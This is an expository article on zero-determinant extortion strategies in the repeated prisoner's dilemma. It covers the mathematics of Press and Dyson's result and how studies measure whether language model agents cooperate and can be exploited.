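# Zero-determinant extortion and what cooperation rates reveal about language model agents

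## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and how a language model plays it

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the repeated version, the same two players play many rounds and can react to earlier ones. Economists and biologists have used it for decades to study how cooperation survives between self-interested agents. AI researchers now use it to test large language models, and the figure they report most often is the share of rounds in which the model cooperated.

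Two agents with the same cooperation rate can differ in how easily they are exploited. Suppose both cooperate in every round of a test, but one would go on cooperating whatever its opponent did, while the other would stop at the first defection. An opponent that knew this could exploit the first agent indefinitely and gain very little from the second. Exploitation can also be subtler. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player can use a "zero-determinant" strategy to force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. The player can choose this relation so that it gains several points for every point its partner gains, which the paper calls extortion. Would a cooperation test show which agents are vulnerable to extortion?

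### The game

In each round the players earn the following points, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs, in their standard letters, are T = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. Press and Dyson call these values conventional, and most of the language model studies use them too.

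The game's payoffs satisfy two inequalities. The first is T > R > P > S. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium in a single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. The second inequality is 2R > T + S, here 6 > 5. It ensures that in the repeated game, two players earn more from steady cooperation, at 3 points each per round, than from taking turns exploiting each other, which averages 2.5.

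Repetition changes the incentives because defecting now can lower a player's score in later rounds. The weight of those rounds depends on the continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows the present one. The expected length of the game is 1/(1 − δ) rounds. Against Grim, a strategy that cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good, a player who always cooperates earns 3/(1 − δ) points in expectation. A player who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when δ ≥ 1/2, so players can sustain it even in a game that lasts two rounds on average.

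Self-interested players have no reason to cooperate if they know which round is last. A defection in the final round cannot be punished, so they defect there. Cooperating in the round before cannot change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, a paper on how strategies evolve under extortion, notes that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is finite and known, but that cooperative solutions become feasible when players cannot anticipate how long they will play. What a prompt tells a language model about the game's length can therefore change which outcomes are equilibria.

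### Strategies with one round of memory

A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round. It consists of five probabilities of cooperating, p₀ for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Press and Dyson order these outcomes cc, cd, dc, dd, with the player's own action first, so cd means "I cooperated and the other defected". The table lists the most common strategies in the form given by Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*.

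| Strategy | p₀ | after cc | after cd | after dc | after dd | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ignores the opponent |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores the opponent |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Copies the opponent's last action |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q | Tit-for-tat, but overlooks a defection with small probability q |
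| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Repeats its action after earning 5 or 3, switches after 1 or 0 |
| Grim | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cooperates only after mutual cooperation |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Defects only when the opponent has just exploited it |

When each strategy plays a copy of itself without mistakes, six of the seven cooperate 100% of the time and earn 3 points a round. These six have p₀ = 1, so both copies cooperate in round one. They also cooperate with probability 1 after cc, so both copies cooperate in every later round. The exception is always defect, which has p₀ = 0 and cooperates with probability 0 after dd, so its copies defect throughout.

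The six matching scores come from two columns of the table. The copies never reach cd, dc or dd, so their play doesn't depend on the last three probabilities. The strategies differ in those three probabilities, which determine how much an opponent can defect without being punished.

### What a cooperation rate counts

A cooperation rate is the share of actions that are cooperative, and its meaning depends on whose actions are counted. An agent's rate includes only its own actions against a particular opponent or set of opponents. A pair's rate includes both players' actions, and a population's rate includes every player's actions across all matches.

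The cooperation rates of a player, its opponent, the pair and the population can differ a good deal. Against always defect, Forgiver cooperates in round one, defects in round two because its opponent defected, cooperates again after the mutual defection, and alternates like this for the rest of the match. Its own rate is 50%, its opponent's is 0% and the pair's is 25%, while the same Forgiver cooperates 100% of the time against its copy. In a large population of Forgivers and always-defectors paired at random, the rate is 37.5% if the two kinds are equally common and 72% if four players in five are Forgivers, even though the strategies are the same in both cases.

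Noise also affects the cooperation rate. An execution error replaces a player's chosen action with the other one, and ε is the chance that this happens in a given round. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, set ε at 10% in their noisy matches, independently for each player. A player who intends to cooperate with probability p then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p. At ε = 0.1, a player who always intends to cooperate does so 90% of the time, and two such players both cooperate in only 81% of rounds. Errors also end mutual cooperation, after which the players' choices depend on the other three probabilities as well.

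### Three ways to get play out of a language model

Unlike a program such as tit-for-tat, a language model doesn't come with its probabilities of cooperating written down. Researchers have had language models play the game in three ways.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues asked the model for one action per round. They gave it the payoff matrix as written rules, along with the history of the match so far, and asked which option it chose. They then added both players' choices and scores to the history and asked again, for ten rounds. The payoffs were 10, 8, 5 and 0. Later studies keep this loop but vary what the model knows. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), the model sees only the ten most recent rounds of a thirty-round match and is told only that there is a good chance the game will continue.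 In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros tell the model the chance that the match will end and have it write down a reason for each move.

This is the most direct method, since the model is actually playing and can use anything in the history it has been shown. But the researcher sees only how the model reacts to situations that arise in the match. Akata and colleagues could report that GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection because they had included an opponent that defected once and then always cooperated. Without such an opponent, a match may not show how a model responds to defection. When Pal and colleagues told five models that a game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round, although the same models had given different answers when asked directly what they would do after a defection.

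Researchers can also count how often a model cooperated after each of the four outcomes and treat these frequencies as a memory-one strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros report such estimates. Pal and colleagues object to treating them as the model's actual rule, because each choice could depend on up to twenty rounds of history. Their objection seems right, since an agent that always cooperates after cd early in a match and always defects after cd later could have an estimated probability of one half of cooperating after cd, even though it never randomised.

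The cooperation rate can also depend on wording. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.2 agents play ten rounds. Rewriting the same persona in a more descriptive format lowered the pair's cooperation rate from 98.2% to 23.0%.

Willis, Du and colleagues asked models to write a complete strategy in plain prose, instructing them to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. A model then translated the prose into a Python function that takes the match history and returns an action, and the functions played matches of 1,000 rounds. The researchers chose this method partly because, in earlier work, models choosing one action at a time had failed to detect even that an opponent was mirroring them.

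Researchers can test how a program reacts to histories that have not occurred in any match. For four-player games, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, ran each program against all 5,461 histories that its opponents could produce over seven rounds. They tested each history thirty times because some programs randomise. With a single opponent, there are only 127 histories to test. A program can also use more than one round of memory. Many of the programs generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2025 study compare the two players' running totals, which no memory-one strategy can do.

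However, this method observes the program, which the model cannot revise during play. The program reacts to its opponent but can fail in situations its rules do not cover. Researchers also have to decide how to handle faulty code. Willis, Du and colleagues repaired bugs by hand where the intention was clear and otherwise discarded the strategy. Willis, Zhao and colleagues regenerated code that would not run but left strategic blunders in, because they considered these part of how the model behaves.

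The results can also depend on which model translates the prose strategies into Python. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) argues that when a model codes its own strategies, the results reflect both its disposition and its skill at Python, and so uses GPT-5.4 Mini to translate for every model. The paper says that the models in the original 2025 study coded their own strategies, but this appears to be a mistake, since Willis, Du and colleagues write that GPT-4o did the coding for both of their models. The criticism does apply to the 2026 study in which each model coded its own strategies. A shared translator makes the comparison fairer but can still misread a strategy, and Zúñiga Bolívar found that switching to a second translator changed one of the paper's headline counts.

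In one variant of the game, strategies are not private. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each model can read the program its opponent used last time before writing its own, so it could find weaknesses in the opponent's code.

Pal and colleagues estimated the probability that a language model cooperates after each outcome by asking it directly what it would do. Their prompt explains the payoffs, labels the actions L and R to avoid suggesting cooperation or betrayal, and asks for a single letter with no explanation. Four versions of the prompt each describe a different outcome of the previous round, and a fifth covers the opening round. They asked each version fifty times and used the share of cooperative answers as the estimate.

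The result is a row like those in the table above, including the entries for situations that never arise in friendly play. One can use this row to calculate the model's expected payoff against any opponent, even one it has never played, which is the main reason Pal and colleagues prefer the method to recording matches. This is a large advantage for studying extortion.

It also has drawbacks. A model that cooperates in all fifty answers could still have a true cooperation probability of 0.93, which means it would defect after about one in every fourteen mutually cooperative rounds. Pal and colleagues also ran the models at settings that make their answers nearly deterministic, so a share such as 21 out of 50 may not hold at ordinary settings.

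A more basic limit is that the prompt describes only one round of history, so the test can't show whether the model uses earlier rounds. Pal and colleagues also tried describing the last two rounds. After mutual cooperation in the latest round, Claude Sonnet 4 always defected if its opponent had exploited it in the round before, and always cooperated otherwise. Four probabilities based only on the latest round can't represent this rule. Testing two rounds of memory takes 21 prompts instead of five, and three rounds would take 85.

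Finally, an agent might respond differently to a described situation than to one it reached through play. Experimental economists have the same worry about people, and *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) tests it. Participants in a sequential prisoner's dilemma first chose a move for each history they might see, then later played in response to other participants' real moves. Their cooperation did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.236). That is mildly reassuring, but the players were human and moved one after another. A language model forty rounds into a match also has a long transcript in its context, which the one-round prompt leaves out.

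## How one player can enforce a linear relation between the two payoffs

In a very long match, a player X who uses a zero-determinant (ZD) strategy with one round of memory enforces a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs per round, however player Y plays. Press and Dyson write this relation as αx + βy + γ = 0, where x and y are the average payoffs of X and Y, and X picks the constants α, β and γ from a certain range. Y's play still affects both payoffs, but it can only move them along this line.

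An extortioner enforces the line x − 1 = χ(y − 1), with χ greater than 1. The 1 subtracted from each payoff is P, the payoff for mutual defection. The extortion factor χ is the number of points X gains above P for each point Y gains above P.

Press and Dyson's proof uses a determinant, which gives the strategies their name. A later proof is shorter and makes it easier to see why the enforcement works.

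### The proof by determinant

Suppose for now that Y also has one round of memory. X cooperates with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ after cc, cd, dc and dd, where X's action comes first. Y's probabilities q₁ to q₄ follow the same order, but with Y's action first. For example, cd for X is dc for Y, so Y then cooperates with probability q₃.

The players choose independently within a round, so the chance of each next outcome is a product of two probabilities.

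| From | to cc | to cd | to dc | to dd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cc** | p₁q₁ | p₁(1 − q₁) | (1 − p₁)q₁ | (1 − p₁)(1 − q₁) |
| **cd** | p₂q₃ | p₂(1 − q₃) | (1 − p₂)q₃ | (1 − p₂)(1 − q₃) |
| **dc** | p₃q₂ | p₃(1 − q₂) | (1 − p₃)q₂ | (1 − p₃)(1 − q₂) |
| **dd** | p₄q₄ | p₄(1 − q₄) | (1 − p₄)q₄ | (1 − p₄)(1 − q₄) |

This is a Markov matrix, M. In a long match, the shares of rounds that end in cc, cd, dc and dd normally settle at constant values v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄. These values form the stationary vector v, which satisfies vM = v. The average payoffs are then x = 3v₁ + 5v₃ + v₄ and y = 3v₁ + 5v₂ + v₄.

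The equation vM = v can be written as v(M − I) = 0, where I is the identity matrix. Cramer's rule, a standard formula for solving linear equations, then gives each entry of v, up to a common factor, as a 3 × 3 determinant from the first three columns of M − I. Press and Dyson add the first column to the second and to the third, which leaves these determinants unchanged. In the top row, the second column becomes (p₁q₁ − 1) + p₁(1 − q₁) = p₁ − 1, so Y's probability q₁ drops out. This happens because the first two columns of M hold the chances of moving to cc and to cd, the two outcomes in which X cooperates. Their sum is the chance that X cooperates, which Y's simultaneous choice doesn't affect.

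Let f₁ to f₄ be any four numbers, one for each outcome. Their long-run average, v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + v₃f₃ + v₄f₄, is proportional to the determinant of the following array, which Wang and Lin (2017) write out in full in *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

| Depends on both players | Depends on X alone | Depends on Y alone | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁q₁ − 1 | p₁ − 1 | q₁ − 1 | f₁ |
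| p₂q₃ | p₂ − 1 | q₃ | f₂ |
| p₃q₂ | p₃ | q₂ − 1 | f₃ |
| p₄q₄ | p₄ | q₄ | f₄ |

For the last column, take α times X's payoffs (3, 0, 5, 1), plus β times Y's payoffs (3, 5, 0, 1), plus γ. The long-run average of these numbers is αx + βy + γ. A determinant is zero whenever two of its columns are proportional. X can therefore make this average zero, whatever Y's probabilities are, by choosing its own so that

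(p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄) = φ[α(3, 0, 5, 1) + β(3, 5, 0, 1) + γ(1, 1, 1, 1)].

This is the general condition for a ZD strategy. The scale factor φ sets how strongly X reacts to each outcome but does not change the line. All four probabilities must also lie between 0 and 1, which rules out many lines.

Wang and Lin show that, with the standard payoffs, every ZD strategy satisfies 3p₁ − 2p₂ − 2p₃ + p₄ = 1. Tit-for-tat, with probabilities (1, 0, 1, 0), satisfies this equation, but always cooperate, always defect, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift, Grim and Forgiver do not.

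### A shorter proof

Akin (2012) gives a proof of a few lines in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* and credits it to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. The proof tracks only the probability c(t) that X cooperates in round t.

Let v₁(t) to v₄(t) be the probabilities of the four outcomes in round t. X cooperates in cc and cd, so c(t) = v₁(t) + v₂(t). X's chance of cooperating in the next round is c(t + 1) = p₁v₁(t) + p₂v₂(t) + p₃v₃(t) + p₄v₄(t). Subtracting one from the other gives

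c(t + 1) − c(t) = (p₁ − 1)v₁(t) + (p₂ − 1)v₂(t) + p₃v₃(t) + p₄v₄(t).

The coefficients on the right are the column that X controls in the determinant. When we sum this equation over rounds 1 to n, the left side reduces to c(n + 1) − c(1). Both terms are probabilities, so their difference lies between −1 and 1 however many rounds there are. After dividing by n, the average of the right-hand side therefore approaches zero as the match goes on. If X's probabilities meet the general condition, that average is φ(αx + βy + γ), so the payoffs must lie on the line.

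This proof assumes nothing about Y. It also covers matches in which the determinant formula cannot give the payoffs. For example, two tit-for-tat players may cooperate forever, defect forever or take turns exploiting each other, depending on their first moves. Such a match has more than one stationary vector, so the determinant is zero whatever numbers fill its last column. Tit-for-tat still enforces x = y in all three cases, with both players averaging 3, 1 and 2.5 respectively.

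Every memory-one strategy except the one that repeats its own last action constrains the outcomes in this way. *Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies* (2020) lists the constraint for each of the sixteen strategies that never randomise. Win-stay lose-shift, for example, makes cd and dd equally common in the long run. ZD strategies are the ones whose constraint amounts to a relation between the two payoffs.

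### The extortion formula

For extortion, X has to hold its own gain minus χ times Y's gain at an average of zero. In the four outcomes X gains 2, −1, 4 and 0 above P, while Y gains 2, 4, −1 and 0. Putting these numbers into the general condition gives

p = [1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0].

The scale φ must be above 0 and at most 1/(4χ + 1), since a larger value would make the second probability negative. The last probability is always 0, so an extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection.

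Press and Dyson work out the case χ = 3. The largest possible φ is then 1/13, and they take half of that, φ = 1/26, which gives p = (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0).

| Outcome | X's gain | Y's gain | X's gain − 3 × Y's gain | X's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cc | 2 | 2 | −4 | falls from 1 to 11/13 |
| cd | −1 | 4 | −13 | falls from 1 to 1/2 |
| dc | 4 | −1 | +7 | rises from 0 to 7/26 |
| dd | 0 | 0 | 0 | stays at 0 |

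Each change in the last column is 1/26 of the number beside it. X becomes less likely to cooperate when it has gained less than three times what Y gained, and more likely when it has gained more. X's chance of cooperating must stay between 0 and 1, so neither imbalance can keep growing.

Suppose Y always cooperates, so that only cc and dc occur, and let c be the share of rounds in which X cooperates. Then c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c), which gives c = 7/11. X averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or 3.73 points per round, and Y averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11 = 21/11, or 1.91. X's gain above 1 is 30/11, three times Y's gain of 10/11. The pair's cooperation rate is 82%, even though X is extorting Y throughout.

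Increasing the factor χ raises X's payoff only a little. Against a full cooperator, X averages (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and Y averages (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). Raising χ from 3 to 5 lifts X's payoff from 3.73 to 3.94 and lowers Y's from 1.91 to 1.59. X's payoff stays below 13/3, or about 4.33, for any χ. As χ grows, Y's payoff falls towards 1, which Y could get by always defecting, so Y has less and less reason to cooperate.

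The scale φ does not appear in these averages, but it limits how far the payoffs can stray from the line during a match. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, bounds the total deviation. For an extortioner, this is X's gain minus χ times Y's gain, summed over all rounds so far, and its expected value stays between −1/φ and 1/φ however long the match lasts. With φ = 1/26, the limit is 26 points. That is 0.026 points per round over 1,000 rounds, but 2.6 points per round over ten, which is too loose to constrain the payoffs much.

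Ueda's result also holds when the average payoffs never converge. For example, an opponent of tit-for-tat could alternate between cooperating and defecting, making each stretch three times as long as the last. Both players' averages then swing forever, but their total scores never differ by more than 5 points.

### Equalizers, generous strategies and tit-for-tat

Extortion enforces one of a wider family of lines, x − κ = χ(y − κ). Both players' gains are measured from the baseline payoff κ, which can lie anywhere from P to R. McAvoy and Hauert (2016), in *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces*, point out that κ is also what the strategy earns against a copy of itself. If both players enforce the same line with χ above 1, the only point that satisfies both equations is x = y = κ. Two extortioners, with κ = 1, therefore earn 1 point each per round.

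Generous strategies set κ to R = 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, so the line becomes 3 − x = χ(3 − y). X's shortfall, R minus its average payoff, is then χ times Y's. With χ = 2, one such strategy is (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4). Against a player who always defects, it averages 7/9 of a point and the defector averages 17/9, so their shortfalls are 20/9 and 10/9.

X thus loses more than Y does when Y defects, but Y still cannot gain by defecting. The sum of the two payoffs never averages more than 6, so neither player can average more than 3 on this line. If X also cooperates in the first round, its strategy is a partner strategy, meaning that it fully cooperates with a copy of itself and no opponent can average more than R against it.

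Tit-for-tat is the case χ = 1, where the line is x = y and the baseline no longer matters. Setting χ = 1 and φ = 1/5 in the extortion formula gives (1, 0, 1, 0). Press and Dyson remark that someone who knew only this ZD strategy might think that tying one player's score to the other's always makes the two scores equal.

An equalizer fixes Y's average payoff but not X's. For instance, the strategy (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) gives every opponent an average payoff of 2 per round. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in two thirds of rounds and Y earns 3 × 2/3 = 2. If Y always defects, X cooperates in a quarter of rounds and Y earns 5 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 2. Ueda simulated this strategy against an opponent that plays at random and averaged the results over a million runs. Y's total score stayed within 3 points of the target, as the bound requires.

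X can set Y's payoff anywhere from 1 to 3. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Shulman, 2012) explains that X cannot go outside this range because Y can guarantee itself at least 1 by always defecting and keep its own payoff to at most 3 by always cooperating.

### Why nobody can set their own score

The equalizer in the last example has no such control over its own payoff. It averages 3.67 against the full cooperator and 0.75 against the full defector.

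A memory-one strategy lets X hold a quantity at a target only if one of X's actions keeps the quantity at or above the target whatever Y does, and the other keeps it at or below. This is because X's chance of cooperating can only stay at 1 or fall after it has cooperated, and can only stay at 0 or rise after it has defected. Y's payoff meets the condition for any target from 1 to 3, because Y gets 3 or 5 points when X cooperates and 0 or 1 when X defects.

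X cannot set its own payoff this way. The target would have to separate what X earns by cooperating (3 or 0) from what it earns by defecting (5 or 1), but these ranges overlap. It would have to be at least 3 and at most 1, or at least 5 and at most 0, which is impossible. The only strategy that satisfies the equations is (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats X's first action forever and enforces no relation between the payoffs.

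### What a longer memory does for the opponent

Press and Dyson prove that if X remembers only the last round, Y gains no advantage by remembering more, even 1,000 rounds. To see why, we can group the rounds by the outcome of the previous round and compute how often Y cooperates in each of the four groups. A memory-one player that cooperated with these probabilities would produce the same long-run frequencies of cc, cd, dc and dd against X, and so the same payoffs. Because X reacts only to the last outcome, Y's use of earlier rounds has the same effect on these frequencies as random choice. Press and Dyson also show that changing strategy from round to round does not let Y escape a linear relation enforced by X.

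The four shares also depend on X's strategy, so the replacement matches Y only against this X. Y would have to play or simulate the match to find the shares. A long memory may still help Y against other opponents, or help it recognise which kind of opponent it faces, but it cannot move the two payoffs off the line while X keeps to its strategy.

Y's strategy still determines where the two payoffs fall on the line. Some simple strategies give the following results against the extortioner with χ = 3 and φ = 1/26.

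| Y's strategy | Y's cooperation rate | X's cooperation rate | X's payoff | Y's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Toss a coin each round | 50% | 29% | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 39% | 21% | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| Always defect | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

In the first three rows X's gain above 1 is three times Y's, apart from rounding, and in the last row both gains are zero. Y can reach any point in between by alternating long stretches of cooperation with long stretches of defection. The two payoffs rise and fall together, so Y cannot lower X's payoff without lowering its own, which is why Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum.

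Y also cannot average more than X. The two payoffs in a round always add to at least 2, so the two gains above 1 cannot both be negative, and on an extortioner's line they never have opposite signs. Both gains are therefore zero or positive, and X's is larger unless both are zero. Wang and Lin prove more generally that, leaving aside some special cases that depend on the first move, a memory-one strategy never averages less than its opponent if and only if p₄ = 0 and p₂ + p₃ ≤ 1. All extortioners meet this condition, as do tit-for-tat and always defect.

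### Other relations and larger games

A longer memory might still help the enforcing player. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) extends the averaging argument to players that condition their moves on several past rounds, so these players also constrain what can happen in a match. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, settle whether the longer memory lets them enforce anything new.

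Dimou and McAvoy consider any quantity whose value in a round depends on the two players' actions, which need not be a combination of payoffs. X can hold the quantity's average at zero if and only if X has one way of playing a round that keeps it at zero or above, whatever Y does, and another that keeps it at zero or below, whatever Y does. Each way of playing can be a single action or a random mix of actions.

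This condition covers strategies with unlimited memory, but the extra memory doesn't let X enforce any more relations. X can enforce every achievable relation by mixing two ways of playing a round, and to set the mix it needs to know only Y's last action and the probabilities X itself used in the last round. Linear programming can find such a strategy efficiently. The condition also implies that a player cannot set its own score in the prisoner's dilemma, however much memory it has.

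X can confine the payoffs to one side of a line, though it generally cannot enforce a curve such as x = y². Dimou and McAvoy start from the generous line 3 − x = 2(3 − y). For each round, they compute X's shortfall from 3 minus twice Y's. X multiplies the negative values by 1.2 and holds the resulting average at zero, so its average shortfall is always at least twice Y's, and the possible payoff pairs fill a two-dimensional region. If the multiplier is 0.8 instead, X's average shortfall is at most twice Y's. In both cases, as on the line itself, an opponent that maximises its own payoff ends up at mutual cooperation.

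A player can also enforce a linear relation in games with more than two actions. McAvoy and Hauert study a game in which each player can donate any amount up to a maximum. X can enforce extortionate, generous and equalizing lines in this game even if X only ever donates nothing or the maximum. Dimou and McAvoy analyse a version with three actions: give up 1 so the other player gains 3, give up 2.5 so the other player gains 4, or do nothing. In this version, X can enforce every enforceable line by reacting only to Y's last action.

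Such simple reactions are enough because donation games are additive, meaning that each payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own action and another that depends on the other player's. The standard prisoner's dilemma is not additive, since defecting brings 2 extra points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, and this makes extortion harder to improvise. A natural attempt is a grudging tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation only 80% of the time and always returns defection. In an additive prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, this strategy enforces a linear relation between the payoffs. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it does not, because the ratio of the two players' gains over mutual defection depends on the opponent. The strategy gains 1.71 points for each point gained by a full cooperator, but only 1.56 for each point gained by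 a player who tosses a coin.

### Does extortion beat tit-for-tat?

Press and Dyson claim in their title that some strategies "dominate any evolutionary opponent", and some commentators concluded that selfishness had beaten tit-for-tat after all. A few months after the paper appeared, Mike Shulman called it astounding but thought this conclusion was badly wrong.

Tit-for-tat owes its reputation to the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Each program met many others, and the one with the most points overall won. Shulman points out that tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a single match. It does well because many of its matches settle into mutual cooperation, which earns both sides many points. An extortioner outscores its opponents, but usually in matches where both score poorly. When it meets tit-for-tat, both end up defecting and earn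 1 point each per round.

A tournament Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran in 2012 supports this. Its roughly twenty programs included an extortioner with χ = 2. According to Shulman, the extortioner won more matches than any program except always defect but came second to last in total points. Shulman suspects that many of these wins were by tiny margins. Always defect, for example, beats tit-for-tat only because it earns 5 points to 0 in the first round, after which both earn 1 per round. The highest total went to a generous ZD strategy with χ = 2. It finished about one percentage point ahead of generous tit-for-tat, which finished about five ahead of ordinary tit-for-tat.

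Shulman is right about tournaments, but a tournament of this kind cannot show how well extortion can do. Press and Dyson's extortioner depends on a partner that adapts its strategy to raise its own score, and Wang and Lin note that none of the entrants did this. Shulman accepts that extortion can succeed against a single opponent that adapts in this way.

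## What it means to be exploitable by an extortioner

Calling an agent exploitable can mean any of four things: it earns less than its opponent, it earns less than it would have from mutual cooperation, it could have earned more by replying differently, or its opponent earns more by extorting it than by cooperating with it. Against an extortioner, an agent that does badly by two of these standards does well by the other two.

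### Four measures

Let x be the extortioner's average payoff per round, y the agent's, and y* the highest average that any strategy could earn against the same extortioner. The last column of the table gives each measure for the extortioner with χ = 3, which enforces x − 1 = 3(y − 1).

| Measure | Formula | Against the χ = 3 extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff gap | x − y | 2(y − 1) |
| Shortfall | 3 − y | 3 − y |
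| Regret | y* − y | 1.91 − y |
| Gain from extorting | x − 3 | 3y − 5 |

Because both payoffs lie on a line, the agent's own payoff determines all four measures. The payoff gap and the gain from extorting rise as the agent earns more, while the shortfall and the regret fall. The gap and the gain therefore rank any two agents with different payoffs in the opposite order from the shortfall and the regret.

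| Agent's strategy | Payoff gap | Shortfall | Regret | Gain from extorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.82 | 1.09 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Toss a coin each round | 1.04 | 1.48 | 0.39 | −0.44 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0.91 | 1.55 | 0.45 | −0.64 |
| Tit-for-tat, Grim or always defect | 0 | 2 | 0.91 | −2 |

An agent that always cooperates earns as much as any agent can against this extortioner, so its regret is zero. It also has the largest payoff gap, and it is the only agent in the table that the extortioner profits from extorting. Tit-for-tat and Grim end up in mutual defection with the extortioner. They match its score and leave it 2 points a round worse off than under mutual cooperation, but they have the largest shortfall and regret.

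Regret is the relevant measure for someone who wants the agent to earn as much as possible from this one opponent, while the gain from extorting shows whether the agent gives others a reason to extort it. That gain is positive only if the agent earns more than 5/3 of a point per round, or more than 1 + 2/χ for a general extortion factor χ. An agent can therefore make extortion unprofitable while still cooperating some of the time, and here choosing each move by coin toss is enough.

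A record of the scores is enough to calculate the gap, the shortfall and the gain. Regret also requires knowing what the opponent would have done if the agent had played differently, and it assumes that the opponent would have kept the same strategy. Much of the debate over Press and Dyson's result is about that assumption.

### Why full cooperation is the best reply

Press and Dyson argue that full cooperation is the best reply to an extortioner that never changes its strategy, so an agent that only tries to raise its own payoff will end up cooperating fully. They add that an agent has a reason to refuse if it believes the extortioner might change.

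The claim about the best reply follows from the enforced relation, which keeps the extortioner's gain minus three times the agent's gain at an average of zero. Each round of mutual cooperation lowers this difference by 4, and each round in which only the agent cooperates raises it by 7. The agent must therefore cooperate alone in four rounds for every seven rounds of mutual cooperation. Over those 11 rounds, it earns 7 × 2 − 4 = 10 points more than it would from mutual defection, or 0.91 per round.

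If the agent instead defects while the extortioner cooperates, each such round lowers the balance by 13, so for every seven of them the agent must cooperate while the extortioner defects in 13 others. Over those 20 rounds the agent earns 7 × 4 − 13 = 15 points, or 0.75 per round, and rounds of mutual defection earn it nothing. The agent therefore does best by cooperating every time, however long its memory, as long as the extortioner keeps to its strategy.

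### Agents that climb their own payoff

Press and Dyson call a player "evolutionary" if it adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without considering the opponent's score or strategy. The mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected to the word in an online discussion, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012). They pointed out that evolution happens to populations, whereas these players adapt.

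If such a player starts from always defect, a small step towards full cooperation raises its score. Suppose it cooperates once after a mutual defection. It loses 1 point in that round, since it earns 0 instead of 1. The χ = 3 extortioner then cooperates with probability 7/26, and after each round in which it cooperates and the player defects, it cooperates again with probability 1/2. The player therefore gets an average of 7/13 of a round in which it defects and the extortioner cooperates. A full round of this kind earns it 4 points more than mutual defection, so its average net gain is 28/13 − 1 = 15/13 points.

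Press and Dyson simulated an agent's whole climb to higher payoffs against an extortioner with χ = 5. In ten runs, they varied how easily the agent could change each of its four probabilities. Every run ended with the extortioner at 3.94 and the agent at 1.59, the highest payoffs possible for both. They had no proof that this always happens. Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2022), in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, credit Chen and Zinger with the first proof and extend it to games in which later rounds count for less.

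Their proof calculates how the agent's payoff changes with each of its probabilities. Raising the probability of cooperating after any of the four outcomes never lowers the payoff. Raising the probability of cooperating in the first round sometimes lowers it, but raises it once the other four probabilities are high enough. Every series of changes that improve the payoff therefore leads to full cooperation. The result covers extortioners, generous strategies and every other ZD strategy that makes the two payoffs rise and fall together.

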